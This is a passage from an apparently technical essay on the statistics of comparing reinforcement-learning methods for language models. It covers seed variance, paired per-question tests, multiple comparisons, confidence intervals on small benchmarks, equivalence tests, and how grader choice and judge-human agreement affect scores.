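The compute needed to repeat a run varies widely. Based on the published training times, one Cue-GRPO run takes about 11 GPU-hours, an SD-Search run 95, and a VEP-RL run 714. Ten more seeds each of Cue-GRPO and GRPO would take little more than 200 GPU-hours, less than a third of a single VEP-RL run. Zheng and colleagues' models took about 600 GPU-hours at 7B and 11,000 at 32B, so even a second seed may be impractical at the larger size.

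The formula for the number of test runs also gives a rough number of training runs if σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ = 0.8 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain takes about ten seeds per method. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had σ = 4.4 points and wanted a 90% chance of detection. They would have needed 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, but they did not have the resources for either.

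A team with a few runs to spare can spend them on the most important baseline instead of training eight baselines once each. If the baseline has n runs with standard deviation s and the new method has only one run, the lead counts as significant when it exceeds

t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The new method would have to lead by about 5.0 times s with three baseline runs, or 3.0 times s with five. For s = 0.8, that is 4.0 or 2.4 points. The calculation assumes that both methods vary equally between seeds, which was badly wrong for `per` in DataFlex-RL.

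If no repeats are possible, a published standard deviation from a similar model and test is better than nothing. If that standard deviation is 0.8 points, single runs of two equally good methods differ by more than 2.2 points about one time in twenty. In Zhang and colleagues' table, RAPO's average is 1.7 points above AEPO's, so variation between seeds could explain the whole lead. RAPO's 4.6-point lead over GRPO is too large to be explained this way, but many of GRPO's scores in the table appear to come from other papers.

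Repeating the experiment on a smaller model takes less compute, but the result may not carry over to a larger one. Compared with uniform sampling, difffilter scored 0.83 points lower at 1.5B and 0.79 lower at 3B, but 0.08 higher at 7B and 1.20 higher at 14B. Except at 7B, these are averages of three seeds, so even the trend could be due to chance. Small models are more useful for discovering that a method sometimes collapses. Testing several checkpoints from one run doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, because the checkpoints all come from the same seed.

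Training runs that a team has already completed can sometimes serve as repeats. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained 15 variants of their recipe, some of which included a second phase of training on answers without reasoning. No two variants were identical, but comparing those that had the second phase with those that didn't gave a difference of 6.9 points. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, and it was the only effect on accuracy that they kept.

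They also found that some outcomes barely depend on the seed. In all three of their repeated runs, the model reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of its reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy varied by 7.7 points. If a method is meant to change a specific behaviour, such as the number of wasted searches, measuring that behaviour directly may give a clear result when the benchmark average cannot.

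If researchers train each method only once and have no outside estimate of how much results vary between runs, they can support a claim only about the two checkpoints, not the methods in general. They can still choose the seed before training starts, report every run they completed, and release the weights and settings so that someone else can repeat the training with a second seed.

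## Deciding whether a small gap is real

A team can repeat its training and tests many times, but it usually has only one set of questions per benchmark. The same checkpoints would score differently on another 30 competition problems, and the methods could rank in a different order. This matters for any claim that extends beyond the test questions.

### Noise from the choice of questions

By the formula given earlier, √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error is 7.9 points for a score of 25% on one year's AIME (30 questions) and 4.4 points for 45% on Bamboogle (125 questions). If two models answered separate sets of questions, the gap between their scores would contain both errors:

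standard error of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This gives 11.2 points on AIME and 6.3 on Bamboogle, so gaps would need to exceed 22 and 12 points respectively to be significant at the 5% level. In Zhang and colleagues' table, the best and worst methods are only 14.2 points apart on AIME24 and 7.5 on Bamboogle.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought this kind of analysis to language-model benchmarks. It treats the questions as a sample from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. This is an idealisation, since AIME problems are not drawn at random from a pool, but any conclusion about questions outside the test needs some such assumption. The paper also recommends comparing models question by question, which is normally possible because the models in a results table answer the same questions. This makes much smaller gaps detectable.

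### Comparing question by question

Let dᵢ be method A's score on question i minus method B's score. For n questions,

standard error of the gap = (standard deviation of the dᵢ) / √n

A question that both models find hard lowers both scores but leaves dᵢ near zero, so shared difficulty cancels out. If each model answers once and each answer is right or wrong, only the questions on which the models disagree matter. With a questions that only A solved and b that only B solved,

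standard error of the gap = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

Suppose A solves 60 of 125 questions (48.0%) and B solves 52 (41.6%), a gap of 6.4 points. These invented results all have the same two totals:

| Overlap between the models | Both right | Only A | Only B | Neither | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 25 | 35 | 27 | 38 | 6.3 | −5.9 to 18.7 |
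| Moderate | 45 | 15 | 7 | 58 | 3.7 | −0.9 to 13.7 |
| Strong | 51 | 9 | 1 | 64 | 2.5 | 1.6 to 11.2 |

Pairing doesn't reduce the standard error if the overlap is no greater than chance, but strong overlap cuts it by more than half and makes the gap significant. Readers can't tell how much overlap there is from the scores of 48.0 and 41.6 alone, which is a good reason for papers to release their per-question results.

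The sign test, also called the exact McNemar test when answers are right or wrong, uses the same counts. If the two checkpoints were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss. The two-sided p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed disagreements, in either direction. For the three rows, it is 0.37, 0.13 and 0.02. When the models make several attempts, dᵢ is the difference between their success rates, and the first formula still applies.

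### How much noise comes from questions and how much from attempts

Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the error in a gap into two parts. Prediction noise is the rerun noise discussed earlier. Data noise arises because the benchmark contains these questions rather than others:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Averaging over more attempts reduces only the prediction noise. An error bar calculated from the spread between repeated runs on the same questions omits the data noise. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for using such error bars.

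Wang applied paired comparison to more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, with one answer per question, the standard error of the gap between two models of similar strength was about the same as the standard error of one model's score:

standard error of the gap ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

Two unrelated models with the same accuracy p would disagree on 2p(1 − p) of the questions. Wang's rule implies that real models disagree on about half as many. When p is near 50%, real models would therefore disagree on about one question in four, rather than one in two.

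The rule allows a quick check when per-question results are missing. In Zhang and colleagues' table, RAPO leads GRPO by 3.1 points on MATH500 and 10.9 points on AIME24. Under the rule, the standard errors are 1.8 and 8.3 points, so neither lead would be significant with one attempt per question. Wang found exceptions to the rule, such as multiple-choice tests on which models score near chance, and all the data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong.

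Prediction noise was usually the larger part. On MATH500, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half of that from the attempts. This makes averaging worthwhile once the comparison is paired, as Wang's figures for HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems, show for models that score about 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
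| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

The balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, another programming test, data noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise dominated at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

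In another example, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. The unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. The paired analysis put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints of each run raised this to 3.5. This is strong evidence of a difference between these two runs, but not between the methods used to train them.

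With K attempts per question, the observed variance of the dᵢ includes some prediction noise, which has to be subtracted to estimate the data noise. Without this correction, Wang's estimate of the paired data variance on MATH500, using five attempts per question, was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far assume independent questions. Many benchmarks break this assumption because several questions concern the same document, website or software project. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which makes variants of grade-school maths problems by changing the details in a template. The standard deviation of a small model's score between samples of 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from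 each of ten templates. In the second case, nominal 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

The standard correction divides n by the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (v − 1)ρ

where v is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source. For the templates, ρ was about 0.74. Ten variants of each template give a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones.

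Software tasks from the same project are much less alike. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical ρ was below 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. Qiu studied the scores of individual models. Pairing two methods' results by task may cancel some of the shared difficulty, so these corrections could be too large for a gap between methods. For a gap, ρ should be estimated from the differences dᵢ.

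Resampling whole sources is a common way to get a reliable confidence interval after an evaluation, but it needs enough sources. In Qiu's tests, the interval covered the true value 85% of the time with ten templates and never with a single software project. A benchmark built from very few sources therefore needs an estimate of ρ from elsewhere, such as earlier models' published results.

### One formula for questions, seeds and attempts

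Adding the variation between training seeds to Wang's two parts gives an approximate formula for comparing methods. Suppose each method has s training runs, and every checkpoint attempts each of n questions m times:

variance of the gap ≈ D²/n + 2T²/s + 2W/(n × s × m)

- D is the standard deviation, over questions, of the true difference between the methods.
- T is the standard deviation of a checkpoint's true score between training seeds. The factor 2 is there because both methods vary.
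- W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance of a single attempt.

More attempts reduce only the last term. The question term shrinks only with more questions, and the seed term only with more seeds. The formula leaves out the effect of different seeds doing better on different questions, which shrinks as n × s grows.

The claim determines which terms apply. The first term does not apply if the claim is only about these questions, and the second does not apply if it is only about these checkpoints. All three apply to a claim that one method is better in general.

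Realistic values show what a typical budget can detect. For scores near 50%, Wang's rule gives a variance of about 2,500 squared points per question. If the questions contribute half as large a standard error as the attempts, D² is 500 and 2W is 2,000. A seed standard deviation of T = 1 point is plausible for a single benchmark, given the earlier studies. With 125 questions, one training run per method and eight attempts,

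variance = 500/125 + 2 × 1² + 2,000/(125 × 8) = 4 + 2 + 2 = 8

The standard error is √8 = 2.8 points. As with the run counts calculated earlier, an 80% chance of detecting a gap requires it to be 2.8 standard errors, which here is 7.9 points. The same calculation gives these smallest detectable gaps, in points:

| Questions | 1 seed, 1 attempt | 1 seed, 8 attempts | 1 seed, unlimited attempts | 3 seeds, 8 attempts |
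|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one AIME) | 25.9 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| 125 (Bamboogle) | 13.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 500 (MATH500) | 7.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

Most of the benefit of repeated attempts at each question comes from the first eight. On the 30 AIME problems, the smallest detectable gap is at least 12 points, even with unlimited attempts. On 2,000 questions, variation between training seeds is the main obstacle to detecting a small gap, so two extra training runs per method help more than any number of extra attempts.

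The table is slightly optimistic because it assumes T is known. A team that estimates T from three seeds needs the larger t values given earlier, and a team with one seed has to take T from another study. Question-level results are very good for estimating rerun noise. In a simulation of 100 coin-toss questions and five runs, Wang's question-level estimate of the variance between runs was about 500 times less variable than an estimate from the five total scores. But question-level results can't be used to estimate T, because the method relies on each question varying separately, and a training seed can shift many questions at once.

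### 21,342 records from two seeds

A paper can evaluate thousands of answers and still have only two training runs per method, as Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) do in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*. Their method, NC-GRPO, adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt for half the attempts in each GRPO group, so that the attempts start from slightly different states. They trained a 7B vision-language model on geometry problems and tested it on five other benchmarks totaling 10,038 questions.

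NC-GRPO's average was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's with the first seed and 0.7 points higher with the second. The exact McNemar test gave p = 0.0007 for the first seed and p = 0.090 for the second. Pooling all 21,342 per-question records from both seeds gave p = 0.00027.

The pooled p-value is small because the test treats every record as independent. That is reasonable for comparing these particular checkpoints, although pooling also counts the same benchmark question twice. For a claim about the method, the independent units are the training runs, which give only two differences, 1.0 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.85, with a 95% t-interval from −1.1 to 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.11.

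NC-GRPO may still have an effect. Two seeds in the same direction are mildly encouraging, and an interval from two seeds is so wide that it would include zero for almost any result. Jerge and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the two-seed results "variance indicators, not distributions" and stating that their paired tests don't measure seed variance.

Large test sets make it easier to mistake seed variation for a difference between methods. A gap of 1.0 point with a p-value near 0.001 implies a standard error of roughly 0.3 points from the questions. If a model's true average varied across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, as in some of the earlier studies, two runs of the same method would differ significantly about 60% of the time. With a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, they would still do so about a quarter of the time. The two GRPO runs here were only about 0.2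 points apart, which suggests a small seed effect, but two runs are poor evidence of that.

Wang checked this by comparing models that differed only in their training seeds. On NQ, a question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than random variation in the questions alone would produce, while on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark, fewer did. In a question-level test, a difference caused only by the seed can therefore look like a real one, and how often this happens depends on the benchmark.

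### Many comparisons in one table

With a 5% criterion, one test of two equal methods gives a false alarm one time in twenty. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

or 40% for ten tests and 54% for fifteen. Zhang and colleagues' rows for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct allow 70 comparisons between RAPO and a baseline on a single benchmark (seven baselines, ten columns). If all the methods were equal, about 3.5 of these would be significant on average.

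Readers usually look for the highest number in each column, where luck can matter even more. Any given one of eight equally good methods has a 74% chance of coming first in at least one of ten independent columns. RAPO comes first in seven, which is too many to explain by independent luck in each column alone, but a lucky checkpoint or better conditions could help it in every column at once.

Luck also affects the size of a lead. If eight equally good methods have scores with independent, roughly normal errors, the highest score is on average 1.4 standard errors above their true score and 0.6 above the second-highest. If rerun noise gives each score a standard error of 5 points on AIME, the top method would lead the second by about 3 points on average, or about one question, when each is run once.

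The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, k. Holm's version, which is never less sensitive, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Jerge and colleagues ran about 15 tests without correction, and the Bonferroni threshold for 15 tests is 0.0033. Their pooled result for the first checkpoints meets that threshold (p = 0.001), but an advantage over a rival method on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, does not (p = 0.007). They describe p-values between 0.006 and 0.05 as only suggestive. The correction accounts only for the number of tests, so a result that passes can still depend on the seed.

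A better approach is to name one main comparison before training, such as the average gain over the strongest baseline, and to treat the individual columns as exploratory. This avoids most of the penalty and removes the temptation to base the main claim on the best column.

*Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) shows how easily a paper can end up highlighting its best benchmark result. Its methods generate attempts from several slightly altered copies of the model's weights. The paper compares three versions with GRPO and other baselines on six mathematics benchmarks, using eight attempts per question, and highlights gains over GRPO of up to 4.17 points for an Olmo model and 5.83 for a Qwen model. These are the largest gaps on the three AIME sets, but the printed standard errors imply that they are only 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors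 from zero. By luck alone, the largest of nine unrelated gaps (three versions on three AIME sets) would average about 1.5 standard errors.

Those standard errors of 2 to 4 points on AIME reflect only the variation across the eight attempts, and the choice of 30 problems adds more uncertainty. The best version leads the overall average by 1.05 points for Olmo and 1.51 for Qwen. The averages carry standard errors of only about 0.4 to 0.5 points, but these should be about 1 point if the errors in the six columns are independent. The two leads would then be only about 0.7 and 1.0 times their own standard errors. Repeated training gives stronger support, as Venkatkrishna and colleagues report that the gain over GRPO held up across three seeds.

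Readers should also check what an error bar represents. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, when AI developers' charts have error bars, they nearly always show standard errors. A bar of one standard error each way contains the true value about 68% of the time, not 95%. If two such bars are equally long and have only a tiny gap between them, the unpaired p-value is 0.16. The essay also reports that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used any statistical test.

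### Which interval to use on a small benchmark

Most of the calculations above rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which an average of many independent results follows a nearly normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that relying on it is unsafe with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions for models with known accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. The nominal 95% interval from the CLT contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the questions, were also too narrow.

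The standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) fails most clearly when a model scores zero. Dong and colleagues' 14B model trained with GRPO solved none of the 12 hardest text-only GAIA questions, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that the model could never solve such a question.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two simple alternatives. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that p itself implies. The Bayesian interval starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After k correct answers out of n, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and its middle 95% is the interval. For the GAIA result and for ARPO's nine correct answers on AIME24, the 95% intervals are:

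| Result | CLT | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 24.3 | 0.2 to 24.7 |
| 9 of 30 | 13.6 to 46.4 | 16.7 to 47.9 | 16.7 to 48.0 |

The CLT interval is useless in the first row, but in the second it is shifted by 2 or 3 points, which would rarely change a conclusion.

Comparisons can go wrong in the same way. ARPO's 14B model solved two of those 12 GAIA questions and GRPO's solved none, so the models disagreed only on those two. The CLT gives p = 0.12, which looks like weak evidence of a difference. But the sign test gives p = 0.5, because if the models were equally good, there would be a 50% chance that the same model would win both.

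Defenders of simple intervals reply that the CLT is good enough when its assumptions hold. Wang considers it applicable above about 100 questions and shows that the standard paired formula, the bootstrap and the sign test then give nearly the same answer. An interval that covers the true value 92.5% of the time instead of 95% is only about 9% too narrow, whereas ignoring the pairing can make an interval twice as wide as necessary. Bowyer and colleagues' simulation also draws the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, so it includes many models near the extremes, where the CLT is least accurate.

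Bowyer and colleagues accept that the CLT usually works when its assumptions are met. But they argue that nobody knows in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are just as easy to run and no worse on large benchmarks. This is convincing for a single score, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code. The exact sign test is equally simple for comparing two models with one attempt per question. Their own paired method, which uses a Bayesian model that allows for correlation between the two models' results, takes more work. Its advantage is largest on very small sets, where almost any realistic gap between RL methods is undetectable anyway.

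*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different Bayesian method for repeated attempts. The method starts with a uniform distribution for each question's probability of success. If the model solves question i in cᵢ of m attempts, the estimate for that question is (cᵢ + 1)/(m + 2), and the model's score is the average of these estimates. One model ranks above another if the gap between their scores is more than 1.645 times the gap's standard error, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the order. When all models make the same number of attempts, these scores put them in the same order as plain averages do, so the method adds information only about uncertainty.

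In simulations with 30 questions, the method needed about 199 attempts per question, or nearly 6,000 per model, to separate true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% with 95% confidence. On AIME25, 20 real models ran 80 times each, and grouping those that the rule could not separate left only 11 distinct ranks.

However, the score in this framework is the average over a fixed set of questions, so the interval shrinks towards zero as the number of attempts grows. After 199 attempts, the method can show that one model is better on these 30 problems, but not whether it would be better on 30 new ones. It therefore doesn't replace Bowyer and colleagues' intervals, which treat the questions as a sample.

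The uniform prior also strongly affects the estimate when there are few attempts per question. ARPO's nine correct answers out of 30 in a single run give an estimate of 43.3% rather than 30%, because each solved question counts as 2/3 and each failed one as 1/3. Hariri and colleagues give a conversion back to the plain average, which is the better number to report. Their second rule is not to declare a winner while the two intervals overlap. When the two results have equal standard errors, this rule requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as a direct test of the difference does at the same confidence level, so it can miss real differences.

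### Showing that two methods are equal

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. With a standard error of 2.8 points, a measured gap of zero has a 95% interval from −5.5 to 5.5 points, so either method could be several points better.

To show that two methods are equal for practical purposes, researchers need to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, before they see the results. They then usually run two one-sided tests, one of whether the true difference is above the lower margin and one of whether it is below the upper margin. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the methods are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the two margins.

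Two results from the repeated-training studies illustrate the difference. SD-Search and Thinker were 0.1 points apart over five seeds, with a 90% interval of about −1.0 to 0.8, so they are equivalent within 1.5 points. Cue-GRPO and GRPO were also about 0.1 points apart in pass@1, but with three seeds the 90% interval is −1.2 to 1.4, which is too wide to show equivalence within 1 point. Liang and colleagues' null results differ in the same way. Even the 95% intervals for difffilter, diffband and tscl lie within 1 point of zero, while the interval for per includes losses of more than 3 points.

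Showing that two methods are equivalent takes at least as much data as detecting a difference between them. If the methods are equal, the equivalence margin must be about 2.9 standard errors to give an 80% chance of showing it. In the Bamboogle example, with one seed and eight attempts, that margin is 8.3 points.

Claims that a method does not reduce other abilities need this kind of test. Jerge and colleagues compared NC-GRPO with GRPO on five tests of general ability, found no significant difference (p = 0.89), and reported reasoning gains "at no measurable general-capability cost". The p-value shows that the observed difference is small relative to its standard error, but not how large a loss remains possible. A confidence interval, compared with a margin for acceptable loss, would have shown whether the loss between the two checkpoints was small enough. Extending that conclusion to the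 method would require more training seeds.

An average difference of zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. With a 3B model, NC-GRPO and GRPO both averaged 45.0 on the five reasoning benchmarks (p = 0.81), but NC-GRPO scored 2.5 points higher on WeMath (p = 0.023) and 2.1 points lower on MathVerse (p = 0.014). Neither difference would remain significant after correction for 15 tests, so both could be due to chance. Jerge and colleagues call NC-GRPO harmless at this size, but if the MathVerse loss is real, someone who needs that kind of reasoning would be worse off. A claim that a method does no harm on any benchmark therefore needs an equivalence test on each benchmark as well as on the average.

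## Choosing a grader and checking it against people

The calculations so far took each right-or-wrong mark as given and estimated only how much luck could explain. The marks also depend on the grader, which has to decide, for example, whether "0.5" is the same answer as "1/2". When methods produce models that phrase their answers differently, such decisions can shift a method's score by several points. More questions or seeds don't remove this error, because the grader treats the same phrasing the same way every time.

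### One question, five graders

Agent papers mostly grade answers with exact match, token F1, containment, a rule-based mathematics checker or an LLM judge. Containment, also called cover exact match, accepts an answer if the reference appears anywhere in it. A mathematics checker such as Math-Verify parses the reference and the model's answer as expressions and compares their values. An LLM judge usually receives the question, the reference and the model's answer.

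Suppose the question is "You toss two fair coins. What is the probability of exactly one head?" and the reference answer is "1/2". The last column shows what a competent judge should do.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 | Mathematics checker | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | accepts | accepts | 1.00 | accepts | accepts |
| The answer is 1/2 | rejects | accepts | 0.50 | accepts | accepts |
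| 0.5 | rejects | rejects | 0.00 | accepts | accepts |
| one half | rejects | rejects | 0.00 | rejects | accepts |
| Not 1/2 but 3/4 | rejects | accepts | 0.40 | rejects | rejects |

Token F1 scores the wrong answer in the last row almost as high as the correct sentence in the second row, and it gives two correct answers a score of zero. Containment accepts the wrong answer. Exact match accepts no wrong answers here, but it rejects three correct ones.

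A rule-based checker is hard to improve on when answers are numbers and the model writes them in the expected place. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) graded mathematics problems with integer answers by passing the last boxed expression to Math-Verify. They then marked 200 responses by hand without seeing the checker's results. Their marks and the checker's agreed on 195. The other five were correct answers outside a box, so all the errors in this sample came from format. Integers are easy to check, though, and few questions about people and places have an answer that a program can compute.

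### When the grader picks the winner

Yanfei Zhang (2025), in *Agent-as-Tool*, trained a Qwen2.5-7B model with GRPO to plan searches that a second model, GPT-4o-mini, then carries out. The comparison with an earlier RL-trained search agent, Search-R1, reports both exact match (EM) and containment:

| Dataset | Search-R1, EM | Agent-as-Tool, EM | Search-R1, containment | Agent-as-Tool, containment |
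|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 58.4 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| HotpotQA | 47.2 | 37.2 | 64.2 | 57.4 |
| 2Wiki | 52.4 | 44.6 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| MuSiQue | 20.8 | 18.4 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| Mean | 44.7 | 40.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |

Switching from exact match to containment changes the winner on 2Wiki and MuSiQue and shrinks Search-R1's average lead from 3.8 points to 0.1. The 2Wiki scores are consistent with a sample of 500 questions, so by the rule of thumb from the previous section, the standard error of each gap on 2Wiki is about 2 points. Search-R1's 7.8-point lead on exact match is clearly more than noise, but Agent-as-Tool's 2.0-point lead on containment could be noise. The switch therefore removes the evidence that Search-R1 is better on 2Wiki, without showing that Agent-as-Tool is.

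Most of the difference comes from how the agents phrase their answers. On 2Wiki, 77% of Search-R1's answers that contain the reference also match it exactly, compared with 64% for Agent-as-Tool and only 50% for an agent built on GPT-4o-mini without any RL. The GPT-4o-mini agent beats Search-R1 on containment, with a score of 69.4, but its exact-match score of 35.0 is 17 points lower than Search-R1's. Longer answers may be correct sentences that exact match rejects, or they may name several candidates, which containment accepts. Distinguishing these cases requires a person or an LLM judge to read the answers.

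Reporting results from a second grader is an easy precaution. In *Just-in-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) use token F1 for three of their four benchmarks because it is the official metric, and report that their gains persist when an LLM judge grades the answers. If a method stays ahead under graders with different weaknesses, phrasing is unlikely to explain its lead.

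### How much rules miss

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the errors introduced by rule-based grading across 36 models and 15 tasks. They asked every model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. A program extracted that answer and compared it with the reference, using exact match for multiple-choice questions, word overlap for questions about a passage, and Math-Verify for mathematics. They used labels from a large language model, Nemotron-Super, as the ground truth. Eleven people checked these labels against 3,212 of their own, which matched 97.5% of the time.

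Rules lost points in two ways. In a parsing failure, the program can't find an answer at all. In a matching failure, it finds the answer but doesn't recognise it as correct. These are some of the results, with each model's average change in rank among the 36:

| Model | Task | Points lost | From parsing | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 | down 13.3 |
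| Llama-3 8B | mathematics | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 | up 4.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 | down 17.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | multiple choice | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | up 5.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | questions about a passage | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 | down 1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | questions about a passage | 18.4 | 0.1 | 18.3 | up 6.5 |

A loss of points distorts a comparison when it affects some models and not others, but a large loss that affects every model doesn't necessarily do so. On questions about a passage, all 13 models in the published table lost between 12 and 31 points, yet none moved by more than about seven places in the ranking. On multiple-choice questions, several models lost almost nothing while others lost more than 20 points, and the ranking changed far more.

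Parsing losses, like the format gains described earlier, should mostly cancel between two trained methods, so these figures overstate the problem for most RL tables. The losses on passages also depend on the overlap rule, which marks long correct answers as wrong. A containment rule would have accepted many of those answers.

Judges did better than the rules if they were large enough. On MATH, the rules agreed with the labels on 73.3% of answers, and general-purpose judges with 12 and 14 billion parameters agreed on about 94%. On HotpotQA, the rules agreed on 75.6% and the same two judges on 89.6% and 86.3%. But a 0.6-billion-parameter judge did worse than the rules on 14 of the 15 tasks. JudgeLM, a family of models trained specifically for grading, agreed with the labels on at most 42.2% of HotpotQA answers.

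Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose a third option, a small text classifier with 210 million parameters, trained on about a million labelled answers. It matched the much larger judges, scoring 93.7% on MATH and 90.8% on HotpotQA, and it runs on a laptop. But the same model labelled both the training and test answers, so the classifier may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

### Preparing a labelled sample

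No published figure can tell researchers how well a judge marks their own agents' answers. They can find out with a few days of labelling:

1. Draw the sample from every method in the table, in equal numbers, and from the final checkpoints. A judge that handles the starting model's answers may fail on what the model writes after training.
2. Write down rules for borderline cases before anyone labels. If the reference is "Saigon", is "Ho Chi Minh City" correct? What about a right answer followed by a false remark, or two candidates joined by "or"?
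3. Have two people label every answer independently. Shuffle the answers, and hide the method's name and any judge's verdict.
4. Calculate how often the two agree before they discuss anything. Then let them settle the disagreements, and keep both versions.
5. Run several judges on the sample, together with some answers that should certainly fail, such as blank ones.
6. Choose the judge on one half of the sample and report its agreement on the other half. The best of nine judges on a sample owes part of its score to luck, like the best of ten checkpoints.
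7. Fix the exact model version, the prompt and the temperature, and save every verdict.

The judge's prompt needs as much care as the choice of judge model. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for search agents, has a good prompt that tells the judge to extract the final answer, compare it only with the reference, and not solve the problem again or defend a different answer. The prompt allows small numerical differences and counts anything ambiguous as incorrect. A judge that tries to solve a hard question itself can become convinced of a wrong answer, and it doesn't need to try when it has a reference.

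A few hundred human labels are enough to rule out a bad judge but too few to separate two good ones. If a judge agrees with people on 81 of 100 answers, the 95% Wilson interval for its agreement rate runs from 72% to 87%. Labelling 400 answers would halve the interval's width. The sign test can compare two judges that graded the same sample.

### Agreement that chance can explain

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which the judge and the person give the same verdict. A poor judge can still score high on this measure. If 90% of an agent's answers are wrong, a program that rejects every answer agrees with people 90% of the time.

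Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement pₒ and the agreement pₑ that chance would produce,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₑ is the share of answers on which the judge and the person would agree if they decided independently. If the person accepts a share a of answers and the judge a share b, then pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

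In these invented results, the judge and the person agree on exactly 90 of 100 answers every time:

| Case | Both accept | Only judge accepts | Only person accepts | Both reject | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers are correct | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.80 |
| A tenth are correct, same judge | 9 | 9 | 1 | 81 | 0.59 |
| A tenth are correct, judge misses half of them | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 0.44 |
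| A tenth are correct, judge rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0.00 |

In the third row, both accept 10 answers, so pₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 and κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Most of the 90% agreement comes from wrong answers that almost any grader would reject.

Kappa also has a weakness, which is that it depends on how common correct answers are. The judge in the first two rows accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones in both cases, but its kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.59 because correct answers are rarer in the second. So a kappa from one benchmark can't be compared with a kappa from a harder one, and a paper should print the four counts as well. The next section uses those counts to work out how a judge's errors affect a score.

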